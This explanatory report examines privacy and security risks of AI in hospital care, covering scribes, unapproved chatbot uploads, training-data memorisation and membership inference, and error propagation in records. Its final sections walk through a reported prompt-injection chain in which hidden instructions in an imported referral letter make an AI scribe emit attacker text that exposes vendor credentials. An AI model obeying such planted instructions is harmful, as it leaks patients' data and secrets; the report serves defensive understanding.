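Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI Use in Patient Care* describes what happens to data in an approved tool, the hospital's AI scribe. If the patient consents, the scribe records the visit and drafts a note from the transcript. The recording is stored temporarily on a secure server and used to produce the transcript, check the quality of the output, and improve the product. The recording and transcript are then routinely deleted, but Johns Hopkins does not say after how many days.

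A recording can contain much that never reaches the note, such as a relative's remark about the patient's drinking. Using it to improve the product also gives it a purpose beyond the patient's own care. If that includes training a model, deleting the recording later won't remove what the model learned from it. (The next section covers whether an attacker can recover training records from a model.)

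### How this differs from a conventional record

If the hospital runs its record system on its own servers, the cardiologist can look up the man's bleeding history without sending anything outside the hospital. The workstation queries the database, which returns the entries, and the system logs who opened the record. Staff can still print or export what they find.

Many hospitals, however, pay an outside company to host their records. That company holds every patient's full history for years, far more than an AI vendor receives with one question. In January 2025 or earlier, an intruder accessed old systems at Cerner, a record supplier that is now Oracle Health. UMC Health System (2026), one of its customers, reports that Cerner notified it on October 20, 2025, about nine months after the first known access. Law enforcement had asked for a delay in notifying hospitals and patients. The intruder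 did not access UMC's own computers.

A supplier can also keep a hospital's data after the hospital stops using its services. Baylor Scott & White was among the many providers affected, although it describes Cerner as a former vendor of its Lake Pointe medical centre.

Doctors also sent dictation to outside companies long before AI scribes existed. A breach at five related transcription and coding companies affected about 4.2 million New Yorkers, according to *Medical data breach settlement requires reforms after 4.2 million New Yorkers affected* (2026). The companies agreed to improve their security and pay at least $300,000, and they could owe another $9.7 million if they break the terms. A hospital that replaces a transcription company with an AI scribe may have no more suppliers than before.

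AI therefore adds most to the exposure of a hospital that used to keep its records in-house. If a hospital's records are already hosted in the cloud, an AI assistant from the same supplier may send data to only one new company, the model provider, or to none if the supplier runs the model itself. *From Algorithm to Exam Room* (Burke, 2026) notes that major record suppliers increasingly build AI listening tools into their own platforms.

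### Staff who use unapproved tools

When an employee pastes patient data into a public chatbot, the hospital usually has no agreement with the company that receives the data. The hospital can't set a deletion date or check who has read the text. Several American institutions reported such cases in 2026.

The largest such incident with a published patient count was at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore, where an employee uploaded a spreadsheet to an unapproved AI tool. The hospital notified 3,182 patients, as Diaz (2026) reported in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. The spreadsheet covered admissions and treatment between May and September 2026. According to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026), it may have included names, medical record numbers, treatment dates and medications, but it held no Social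 Security numbers or financial account details.

An internal review found the upload. The hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation from the tool's history, and asked the company that runs the tool to delete the data. It is not publicly known whether the company kept a copy or anyone there looked at the data.

People working on radiology research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient data into AI tools without the patients' permission. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the institution learned of this on September 6 and published a notice on November 5. *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on coverage in the trade publication The HIPAA Journal, dates the uploads to between June 10 and 20, so Weill Cornell took at least 11 weeks to find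 out.

The data included medical record numbers, examination dates and diagnoses, but no names or addresses. Leaving out names and addresses lowers the risk, but the data are not anonymous, because anyone with access to the hospital's systems can look up a patient by record number. Weill Cornell found no sign of misuse, suspended the research and asked for the data to be deleted. A hospital in this position can check its own systems, but it must rely on the AI company to learn what happened to the uploaded copy.

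The Washington State cases involved far fewer people but more revealing text. At Lake Burien Transitional Care Facility, a state-run mental health facility, an employee repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries. 葉 reports that the uploaded summaries contained names, diagnoses and medications. The state wrote to the families of 12 patients there, and similar uploads affected four patients at Western State Hospital. Both facilities told the employees to delete the uploaded material before closing their accounts. 葉 does not explain how the facilities discovered the uploads or mention any misuse.

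Such mistakes can happen even in officially approved projects. Loma Linda University Health (2026) disclosed that somebody inadvertently uploaded a file to an external AI platform on May 25, during a study that its ethics board had approved. The file may have included record numbers, dates of birth and details of orthopaedic care. The HIPAA Journal noted that the number of people affected was not yet public.

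In an earlier Canadian case, an AI tool collected patient data without anyone uploading them. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes how Otter's AI meeting assistant joined a physicians' meeting at an Ontario hospital in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

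### Why a text box invites more data

A conventional form limits what staff can enter. An order for a potassium test has fields for the patient, the test and its urgency, but no field that would hold a spreadsheet. The software can also reject a name typed into a date field. A chatbot's text box takes free text, so staff can paste in a discharge letter.

The tool also works better with more information, so a nurse who wants a case summary gets a more useful draft by pasting in the full notes than by describing the patient in general terms. Removing every name, date and record number first could take longer than writing the summary by hand, particularly since names can appear anywhere in a note.

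Email also accepts free text, and staff have long emailed patient data to the wrong people. But they seldom have a reason to email a whole record to a stranger, whereas entering one into an AI tool gets them a finished piece of work.

Conventional snooping usually has a different motive. In an earlier breach at Weill Cornell, a former employee looked at the records of 516 people for reasons unrelated to the job, according to Paubox's *Weill Cornell Medicine discloses insider breach*. The employee at Lake Burien, by contrast, was trying to get work done, and the uploads at Weill Cornell and Loma Linda were for research. If a hospital bans public chatbots without offering a useful alternative, staff still have the same reason to use them.

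### How common is unapproved use?

Imprivata, a digital security company, surveyed 250 health security and AI strategy officials, and 72% said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal IT approval, Bettelheim reported in October 2026. Imprivata sells a product for controlling AI agents in health care, so it benefits when hospitals worry about them. The 72% is the share of officials who reported unapproved deployment, so it could be just as high if each of them knew of only one unapproved tool.

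A survey of 518 health care professionals and administrators produced lower numbers. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells AI tools for health care, conducted it in December 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*, 40% had come across an unauthorised tool in their organisation and 17% had used one. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The headline's 57% is the sum of the first two figures, which is correct only if no one was counted in both. Wolters Kluwer (2026) rounded the 17% up to "nearly 20%" in its announcement.

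People may not admit to breaking a rule, so 17% could be too low. But using an unauthorised tool doesn't necessarily expose patient data, since a doctor may ask a public chatbot about a drug's side effects without mentioning a patient.

Workers in other industries use AI tools without approval too. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees admitted doing so, often through personal accounts. Okta also sells security software, and its sample differs too much from Wolters Kluwer's to show whether health care workers are more careful.

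### Many hospitals, few suppliers

A breach at a supplier can expose the patients of many institutions, rather than just one as with an employee's upload. In January 2026, an intruder got into the systems of Xsolis, an AI company that helps health systems coordinate care and review whether it is necessary. *1.4 million patients, 7 health systems caught in AI company data breach* (2026) attributes the breach to a targeted phishing attack and mentions no attack on an AI model. The health systems affected included Mayo Clinic and UW Medicine. As at Cerner, the danger came from one company holding many hospitals' data.

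AI tools can make a hospital dependent on a model provider as well as on its vendors, and the hospital may not notice. It might buy a scribe from one vendor and a letter assistant from another when both run on the same provider's model. If that provider has an outage, both tools stop. Doctors can write their own notes for a day, but a hospital that has cut clerical staff because of the tools would have more trouble.

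Products built on the same model can also share its weaknesses. If a sentence planted by an attacker misleads the model in one product, the same sentence may work in the others, unless their vendors have added protection.

One advantage of a shared supplier is that it can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers, so customers did not have to install a patch. If each hospital had run its own copy of the software, those that were slow to patch it would have stayed exposed.

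### What contracts and local models can do

An approved tool gives staff an alternative to public chatbots and the hospital some control over what happens to the data. But staff have to know which tools are approved. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 51% of respondents who were aware of their organisation's AI policies knew of a policy that listed approved and unapproved tools.

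A business associate agreement makes the vendor legally responsible for protecting the data, but a standard agreement may not cover everything an AI vendor does with them. Guidance in For The Record, a trade magazine, recommends AI-specific terms on data retention, model training and incident response. Even a good contract can't retrieve stolen data, and the Cerner case showed that it can't guarantee patients will hear of a breach quickly.

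Under no-retention terms, the provider agrees not to store the request or the answer after responding, so an intruder who breaks in a month later finds nothing from that conversation. But the provider still handles the text while answering, and the terms may not bind the vendor, whose application can keep its own logs and saved conversations. The hospital usually cannot verify that the provider deleted the data.

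Deleting everything also makes attacks harder to investigate. If a malicious letter changed a patient's summary, investigators would want to see exactly what the model received. HHS advises health care organisations to review activity in their information systems regularly, which requires some record of that activity. A hospital could keep the detailed logs itself and have its suppliers keep none, but it would have another set of sensitive data to protect.

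A hospital can avoid sending data to a model provider by running a model on its own servers. This also keeps the tool working when an outside provider is down. But the hospital has to buy the hardware, patch the software and control access to the logs, which would be hardest for the hospitals least able to afford a security team. A local model can also still follow instructions planted in a letter. Sakib and colleagues used false specialist notes to mislead open models, which a hospital could run itself.

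Whichever arrangement it chooses, a hospital can reduce the exposure by sending the model less patient data. For example, the letter assistant could search only the last two years of a patient's record. Fewer pages would then leave the hospital, but the cardiologist might not learn about a serious bleed from ten years ago.

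## Can an AI model reveal the patients it was trained on?

Training on patient records can leave traces of those patients in a model, and the traces remain even if every company deletes its logs and saved conversations. A conventional record system stores the history of the 71-year-old man with the irregular heartbeat in entries filed under his patient number, so the software can check who is requesting them and refuse access. A trained model has no such entries, and whatever it retained from his record is spread across parameters it also uses for every other patient. The hospital can decide who may use the model, but it can't set a separate access rule for his information.

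### Why models memorise some records

A model has memorised a training record if it retains that record in a form that someone can recover. This happens because training adjusts the model to reduce its error on each example. If thousands of patients have pneumonia that looks much the same on an X-ray, the model can reduce its error on all of them by learning the general pattern, and no single patient makes much difference. If a patient has a very rare combination of findings, the model can learn the right answer only from that patient's record.

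Repetition has a similar effect, because each copy of a record adjusts the model in the same direction again. Developers usually train a model on the same data several times. Hospital data also contain many near-copies, because doctors paste earlier notes into new ones and people with chronic diseases come back for similar scans.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known early demonstration that a language model can reveal text it was trained on. The researchers had GPT-2, an OpenAI model trained on web pages, generate a large amount of text, then searched it for passages copied from the training data. They found about 600, some of which contained people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some passages appeared in only one document in the training data.

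### What an attacker can try to recover

An attacker can try to get three kinds of information from a model. Verbatim extraction recovers a passage or image from the training data. Attribute reconstruction fills in a missing detail, such as a diagnosis, about a patient the attacker already knows something about. Membership inference reveals only whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

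| Attack | What the attacker needs to know | What access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Nothing about a particular patient, though part of a real note makes it much easier | Sending prompts and reading the answers |
| Attribute reconstruction | Part of the patient's record, such as a list of medicines | Sending prompts, often many times, to see which answer comes up most |
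| Membership inference | The patient's record, or enough of it to get a telling response | Usually the model's confidence in its answers, and similar models for comparison |

None of these attacks requires access to the hospital's network. If the developer has published the model's parameters, the attacker can run the model privately, with nobody limiting or logging the queries.

Still, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* that an ordinary data breach is often a simpler way to get sensitive information. A stolen password may give an attacker whole records, while a model usually leaks fragments. Leaks from a model matter most when people can use the model but aren't allowed to see the records, for example because a hospital has shared the model with other institutions.

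### Passages from hospital notes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested extraction on real hospital notes. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details left in. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%.

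Fine-tuning also made the model repeat its training data. When the prompt contained 50 tokens, 2.3% of the outputs included a run of at least 30 tokens copied from the training record. With 500 tokens, 28.2% did. The figure for 500-token prompts was already 7.2% before fine-tuning, probably because medical notes contain many stock phrases.

Across 10,000 outputs, the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 identifiers that appeared in the corresponding records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. This doesn't mean that it exposed 3,192 patients, because one output can contain several identifiers, a name may belong to the doctor who signed a report, and an age can be right by chance. But when the team read 200 outputs that overlapped with the original notes, they found 98 sensitive details that standard lists of identifiers leave out, including histories of substance abuse and family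 trauma.

Memorisation rose early in training, while the model's diagnoses were still improving, so stopping sooner would not have been enough to avoid it. Stopping when the model was most accurate did limit memorisation. Over three more passes through the data, the share of outputs with copied text rose from 7.5% to 11.6%, and accuracy fell.

An outsider would rarely have 500 tokens of a patient's note to use as a prompt, but a doctor has them whenever they write one, so staff could trigger a leak by accident. In one of Tonekaboni and Stempfle's hypothetical scenarios, a doctor writing a discharge note accepts an autocomplete suggestion that contains another patient's name and phone number.

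### Remembering a patient or making a good guess

A model can correctly state a diagnosis it wasn't given without having memorised the patient's record. If a blood test shows very few CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, a doctor who has never met the patient might suspect HIV, and a well-trained model should too.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) describes six tests designed to measure memorisation and distinguish it from this kind of inference. The team applied the tests to EHRMamba2, a model that reads a patient's coded diagnoses, drugs and test results in order and predicts what comes next. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, so the team knew which patients were in the training data.

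In one test, the team removed the codes for a sensitive condition from a patient's record and checked whether the model predicted the condition anyway. They counted a prediction as positive if the model made it in more than 30% of its attempts. Given only the patient's age, the model never passed this threshold. Given the first 50 codes, it passed the threshold for a mental health condition in 202 cases and was right in 72% of them, although only about 6% of patients had such a condition. It identified only 11% of the patients with such a condition.

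Only some of these predictions had an obvious medical basis. For example, the model predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record showed little more than a history of falls and a short emergency department visit. To investigate such cases, the team changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may be recalling one person. In the two cases the team describes in detail, the prediction stayed much the same for similar ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern.

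This test can't settle every case, because age affects the risk of many diseases, so a prediction can change with age for good medical reasons. A stronger test is to train the same model with and without the patient's record and compare the answers, but this takes far more computing power. The team also tried membership inference on 10,000 records and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one model.

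A model's correct guess about someone can invade their privacy even if their record was never in the training data. If an employer enters a worker's list of medicines and the model correctly infers that the worker has HIV, the worker has lost control of that information, and preventing the model from memorising its training data would not have protected them.

### What a membership test tells an attacker

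Membership inference works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions about records they were trained on. The attacker submits a patient's record and compares the model's confidence with that of similar models, ideally some that were trained on the record and some that weren't.

Suppose a model trained on the records of 1,000 people from a town of 100,000, and an attacker tests everyone in the town. The test catches 10% of the members (people in the training data) and gives a false alarm for 1% of everyone else:

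Members flagged: 1,000 × 10% = 100

Non-members flagged: 99,000 × 1% = 990

Share of flagged people who are members: 100 ÷ (100 + 990) ≈ 9%

The test is wrong about ten of every eleven people it flags, but a flag still raises the chance that someone was in the training data from 1% to 9%. A flag reveals little beyond a possible visit if the data came from a general hospital, but it suggests an HIV diagnosis if all 1,000 people in the data were patients at an HIV clinic. An employer who rejected everyone the test flagged would harm 100 of the clinic's patients and 990 people who had never been there.

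The share of training records a test can identify depends heavily on the false-alarm rate allowed, and it varies widely between models. In *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, an LLM fine-tuned to answer questions about patient records. They tried to distinguish 10,000 question-and-answer pairs in its training data from 10,000 others. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their test identified about 1.5% of the training pairs, barely more than the 1% expected from guessing.

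Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, had much more success with chest X-rays. They trained small classifiers on top of existing image models, using two public collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14. The table applies the results for Llemr and for the leakiest classifier on each collection to the town of 100,000.

| Model | Members caught | False alarms | People flagged correctly / wrongly | Share of flagged people who are members |
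|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 1% | 100 / 990 | 9% |
| Llemr | 1.5% | 1% | 15 / 990 | 1.5% |
| Classifier, NIH X-rays | 7.2% | 0.1% | 72 / 99 | 42% |
| Classifier, CheXpert X-rays | 12.4% | 0.1% | 124 / 99 | 56% |

The two X-ray tests identify roughly as many members as the worked example, but with a tenth of the false alarms. Askari and Golnari treat the CheXpert result as an upper bound because the underlying image model had already been trained on CheXpert.

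The risk also depends on the type of data. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same test on the same small LLM identified 41% of the training examples from one medical dataset but only 1% from another.

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue that membership inference is a weak threat under realistic conditions. By their standard, an attack should be right about at least 95% of the people it flags when 10% of candidates were in the training data, and it should work on an accurate model at a reasonable cost. They also note that an attack requires prior knowledge that the attacker could plausibly have. Someone who already has a patient's X-ray and diagnosis may learn little from finding out that a model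 was trained on them.

The 95% standard makes sense for proving that someone was in a dataset, but it is too strict as a measure of possible harm, because an insurer or employer could act on much weaker evidence. If 10% of candidates were in the training data, 93% of the people flagged by the CheXpert test would have been in it, just short of the standard.

### Patients hidden by the average

An average catch rate can also hide a few patients who are very easy to identify. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk to individual patients in seven datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, then compared the models that had trained on a given patient with those that hadn't. The attack did little better than guessing when averaged over all patients, but it was almost always right for a small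 number of them.

This group grew with the size of the model. On a set of skin images, the smallest model allowed near-perfect attacks on none of the patients, while one of the larger models allowed them on about one in ten. The larger model was also much better at diagnosis. In emergency department records, some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs.

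Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed 1% of those emergency records as in the data overall. Unusual records may explain some of these differences. In Askari and Golnari's study, patients with many findings, rare findings or unusual X-rays were easier to identify. Removing much of the information about age, race and sex from the data the classifiers used did not reduce the leakage.

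Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published X-ray models, using only one other public model for comparison and no specialised hardware. The attacks scored 0.61 and 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the X-rays that were in the training data came from different collections than those that were not, so the scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

Memorisation may harm patients even without an attack. A second study by Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026), simulated patients returning for another examination after a model had been trained on their old records. If they had developed a new condition, the model was more likely to miss it than an otherwise identical model that hadn't been trained on those records. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and no one has yet measured the effect in real care.

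### De-identified and synthetic records

Hospitals usually remove names and other identifiers before they use records for training. The most common method under HIPAA is to remove 18 types of identifier, which is enough only if the hospital doesn't know that the remaining information could identify someone. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. The GDPR treats data as personal for as long as someone could reasonably link it to an individual.

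De-identification makes a leak less harmful but doesn't stop a model from memorising records. Tonekaboni and Stempfle describe a hypothetical woman who has posted online about her symptoms and her visit to a sleep laboratory. A model that writes example clinical notes then produces one very close to her real note. The generated note contains no name, but someone who has read her posts could recognise her and learn things she had kept private.

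Software can also overlook identifiers. A leading detection tool missed 30 in Li and colleagues' 200 outputs. Scans are even harder to anonymise because the image itself can identify the patient. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* gives the example of facial features that remain visible in a brain MRI.

Synthetic data are artificial records or images that a generative model produces after training on real ones. They let researchers work with realistic data without seeing any real patient's record. But the generator can memorise its training data, like any other model, and its output may include near-copies of real patients' data. Copying is especially likely when the training set contains duplicates.

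A developer can reduce this risk by removing duplicates before training and comparing the synthetic records with the real ones before release. The comparison needs to cover near matches as well as exact ones, because a slightly altered scan may still show a recognisable person. Developers can also use membership inference to test whether an attacker could tell from the synthetic records that a known patient was in the training data. *Generating synthetic mixed-type longitudinal electronic health records for artificial intelligent applications* reports such a test of EHR-M-GAN, a generator of artificial patient histories.

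### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a trained model. At each step of training, software calculates the change each record would make to the model, shrinks any change that is too large, and adds random noise to the total.

For the formal definition, let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ by one record. Let *M* be the training procedure, and *S* any set of models it could produce. The training is differentially private if, for every such *D*, *D*′ and *S*,

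P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

The same limit applies to membership tests. If δ is small enough to ignore, the share of members caught can be at most e^ε times the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a test with 1% false alarms can catch at most 2.7% of members. In the town of 100,000, it would flag no more than 27 members along with 990 other people. With ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000, and the limit is too loose to give useful protection.

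Developers also have to decide whether to protect each record or each patient. In their study of returning patients, Knolle and colleagues trained models on electrocardiograms with each kind of protection. Protecting each record reduced the effects of memorisation, but many remained even at ε = 1 because one patient's recordings resemble each other. Protecting each patient almost eliminated the effects on that patient's later recordings.

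Stronger protection also made the models less accurate on new patients. This shows that one of the researchers was too optimistic in saying that differential privacy's modifications "do not affect the model's calculations", as quoted by the Technical University of Munich, where some of the team work (TUM, 2026). However, the results probably overstate how much accuracy is lost by protecting whole patients, because the team did this by discarding all but each person's latest recording, which left the models with less to learn from.

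The loss is likely to be greatest for rare diseases, because the noise hides what the model could have learned from a few unusual patients. Knolle and colleagues cite research suggesting that models need to memorise some of their training data to perform as well as possible on rare cases. A hospital may therefore have to choose between protecting these patients' privacy and diagnosing others like them more accurately.

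Simpler measures can sometimes reduce leakage with little loss of accuracy. When Askari and Golnari cut the training of one CheXpert classifier from 30 passes through the data to 5, the share of highly exposed patients fell from 59% to 3%, and accuracy did not drop. Shorter training lowered another classifier's accuracy slightly. Unlike differential privacy, shorter training gives no guarantee against a better attack. It may be enough for a model that stays inside a general hospital, but a published model trained only on people with HIV needs stronger protection.

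### Deleting one patient from a trained model

If the man with the irregular heartbeat asks a hospital to delete his data, staff can find his entries in a database and remove them. But as with poisoned images, deleting his record from the training set doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Each adjustment during training starts from the values left by the previous one, so his record affected every later adjustment, and developers can't simply subtract its effect.

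Retraining a large model without a patient's record can cost millions of dollars, and the next patient's request would require retraining it again. Developers can lower the cost by dividing the data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' answers. They then have to retrain only the model that used the patient's record, but each model learns from less data and may be less accurate.

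Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on the record. It is hard to prove that they have worked, because a membership test that no longer detects the man may be too weak to find his remaining traces.

Other hospitals may also have downloaded the model and trained it further (fine-tuned it), which doesn't reliably remove what it memorised. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, which used published clinical guidelines, up to 87% of the memorised passages were the same before and after fine-tuning.

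The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but it is less clear how this right applies to traces of that data in a model. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle the question, since it sets no threshold for how much memorisation is acceptable.

For a tool like the letter assistant, the hospital can avoid most of these difficulties by not training the model on its patients' records. The assistant can instead retrieve the man's history from a database when the cardiologist needs it. Access rules apply to the record there, and staff can delete it, but a planted instruction could still make the model leak whatever is in its context.

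## What happens when AI output enters records, feeds other software or triggers actions?

If a conventional record system shows something false, either someone entered the wrong data or a programmer wrote the wrong rule, and staff can usually find out which. An AI scribe or letter assistant writes new sentences, and some may not be based on anything anyone said or entered.

False AI output does harm only once a person or program relies on it. This can happen quickly in a hospital because doctors sign AI drafts into the record, other programs process the text, and AI agents can act on their own output before a doctor has read it.

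### A false sentence in the clinical record

Suppose the 71-year-old man with the irregular heartbeat tells the cardiologist that his brother once had a serious stomach bleed. The AI scribe's draft note lists the bleed in the patient's own history. The cardiologist is running late, skims the draft and signs it.

From then on, the sentence appears in the record as the cardiologist's own statement. Coding software turns it into a billing code for a history of bleeding, and the hospital sends the code to the insurer. A junior doctor copies the sentence into an admission note. A year later, the letter assistant retrieves both notes and writes that the man has a documented history of serious bleeding. A doctor who finds that two notes, a billing code and a summary agree has good reason to believe them, although all four come from one sentence. Doctors often prescribe blood thinners to prevent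 strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, but they hesitate after a serious bleed, so the man might not get a drug he needs.

Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that evaluations of scribes miss this kind of harm because they focus on the quality of the first draft. After a doctor signs a note, other people and programs copy, summarise and code it, and feed it to further AI tools, so small errors can compound across a patient's record. Sorin and Klang want researchers to measure safety at these later stages, but they don't establish how often errors spread.

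Some invented numbers show why the first draft can be a poor guide. If 1% of signed notes contain a new false statement that matters for treatment, and a patient accumulates 20 notes, the chance that at least one of them contains such a statement is

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

This assumes that the errors are independent. A test of single drafts would report only the 1%. Later readers will correct some of the errors. If each doctor who reads the record has a 20% chance of noticing a particular error and correcting it, the share that survives five readers is

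0.8^5 ≈ 33%

The true share could be lower, because some errors are obvious, or higher, because a doctor who corrects the original note may not know that copies exist. To find out, a hospital would have to track a sample of false statements in signed notes and count how many reached other notes, insurance claims and treatment decisions.

Errors spread through medical records long before AI. Doctors mishear patients, and the habit of pasting old notes into new ones, which Sakib and colleagues describe, spreads a human's mistake as easily as an AI's. An AI scribe might even reduce the total number of errors, since doctors who type up notes from memory at the end of the day also forget things.

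An AI scribe changes how errors arise and who might catch them. A tired doctor tends to leave things out, and a gap in a note may prompt the next reader to ask about it. A scribe's draft is usually fluent and complete, so a false sentence looks like the true ones around it. Because one product writes notes for thousands of doctors, a fault in it can produce the same kind of error in all their clinics. If a hospital later trains a model on those notes, the training data will include the errors.

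### Telling an accident from an attack

The scribe confused the two brothers by accident. An attacker could put the same sentence into the record on purpose, for example by hiding text in a referral letter that makes the letter assistant report a serious bleed. The patient would be in the same danger either way, but the hospital would need to respond differently. After an accident, it should check other notes by the same product and tell the vendor. After an attack, it should look for other documents from the same sender and warn other hospitals that may have received them.

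An investigator can't tell the two cases apart from the signed note. In both, an authorised doctor signed it from the usual account during a normal clinic, and nobody has altered the file since. The access log contains nothing suspicious, although it would expose an intruder who used a stolen password to edit a conventional record.

Running the model again may not show whether an attack caused the error. LLMs usually pick each token partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same input can produce different text, and the vendor may have updated the model since. An error that doesn't recur may have been a chance invention or an attack that works only some of the time, while one that does recur could come from a planted instruction or a phrase that the model regularly misreads.

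The best evidence is a saved copy of everything the model received.

| Cause of the false statement | What the saved context would show | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread or invented something | No source for the statement, or a source with a different meaning | Other notes by the same product |
| A sender made an honest mistake | The statement, in an incoming document | The sender's own records |
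| A sender planted a false statement | The statement, in an incoming document | Other documents from that sender |
| A sender planted an instruction | The instruction, possibly in hidden text | Other documents with similar text |
| Someone poisoned the model | No source, though a trigger may be present | Other answers on the same subject, and the model's supplier |

Even with the context, some causes are hard to tell apart. A false diagnosis in a specialist's letter reads the same whether the specialist was mistaken or lying. A statement with no source could come from a poisoned model or an ordinary one.

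If nobody kept the context, investigators will probably assume that the model made a mistake. That is a sensible guess in any single case, since models make mistakes every day, but it also lets a careful attacker pass off an attack as an ordinary error.

### When other software trusts what a model writes

Programs often pass a model's output to other software, such as a web browser, a database or a document generator, that treats certain sequences of characters as commands. Web developers learned from attacks such as SQL injection to check or neutralise text that users type before another program processes it. A model's output needs the same checks, because anyone who can influence what the model reads may be able to influence what it writes. Some developers take less care with this output because it comes from their own system.

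EchoLeak exploited this weakness by getting Copilot to include in its answer an image address that the employee's software loaded automatically. A case in health care could have had far worse consequences. In autumn 2025, a researcher at HiddenLayer, a company that sells AI security products, noticed their doctor using an AI scribe during an appointment. The company's team examined the product and, within two hours, found a way to reach the vendor's passwords through a patient's document. According to HiddenLayer's *The Silent Global Breach* (2026), the scribe documented care for more than two million patients a week in several countries.

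The attack began with instructions hidden in a document, such as a referral letter or a diagnostic report from another clinic. A clinician imported the document during routine work, and the scribe's model read the hidden text along with the rest. The vendor had no detector for injected instructions, and the product's standing instructions were too weak to stop the model from following the hidden instructions.

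The model then wrote text that included material the attacker had chosen. The vendor's servers passed this text, unchecked, to a service that created PDFs. HiddenLayer doesn't publish the exact flaw in that service, but many such services convert a web page into a PDF. A web page can refer to other files, such as a clinic's logo, and the converter fetches them while building the document. A converter without restrictions can also fetch private files from the server it runs on, which an outsider couldn't reach directly.

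HiddenLayer reports that the PDF service could read internal files and environment variables, the settings a program loads at startup, where developers often keep passwords. The exposed data included full credentials for two cloud platforms, keys for the vendor's OpenAI and Anthropic accounts, payment credentials, and details of the vendor's connections to major record suppliers. An attacker could have sent the data to an outside address or hidden it in an invisible layer of a PDF that looked normal to the clinician.

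Transcripts of doctor-patient conversations from the previous two weeks were also accessible. At more than two million patients a week, that could be over four million consultations if the vendor kept a transcript of each. Keeping transcripts for less time would have reduced that number but would not have protected the passwords.

Most links in this chain were conventional flaws, as the table shows.

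| Link in the chain | AI weakness or conventional flaw? | Would it matter in software without a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A document contains hidden instructions | AI | Not by itself; a document store would simply save the text |
| The model follows them and writes the attacker's material | AI | No |
| Servers pass the text on without checking it | Conventional flaw, with a new source of text | Yes, wherever users can enter text |
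| The PDF service can read private files | Conventional | Yes |
| Passwords and keys are within the service's reach | Conventional | Yes, for anyone who gets that far |
| Data can leave in a PDF or go to an outside address | Conventional | Yes |

The AI weaknesses let an attacker without an account exploit the PDF service by hiding text in a letter that a clinician then imported. A registered user might have been able to exploit the service directly by typing into a note, if it handled typed text in the same way. The conventional flaws determined how much the attacker could take. If the PDF service had been unable to read private files, the attack could still have caused the model to write a false note, but it could not have exposed the vendor's passwords.

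HiddenLayer's account warrants caution. The company names neither the vendor nor the PDF software, so outsiders can't check the findings and hospitals can't tell whether they use the product. HiddenLayer also benefits from alarm about AI security, and its account ends with an invitation to book a demonstration of its platform. Despite the word "breach" in the title, HiddenLayer describes what its researchers found and reports no theft by criminals. It doesn't say whether the vendor has fixed the flaws.

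The general pattern is still believable. EchoLeak also combined an instruction in an outsider's message with ordinary software flaws, and Microsoft confirmed and fixed that one. HiddenLayer adds that the scribe's vendor held several recognised security and privacy certifications. (The next section considers what such certifications are worth.)

### How a sentence becomes an action

An AI agent acts by writing requests that ordinary software carries out. If the agent reaches a false conclusion, it can put an error in a summary or change a patient's treatment, depending on which program receives the request.

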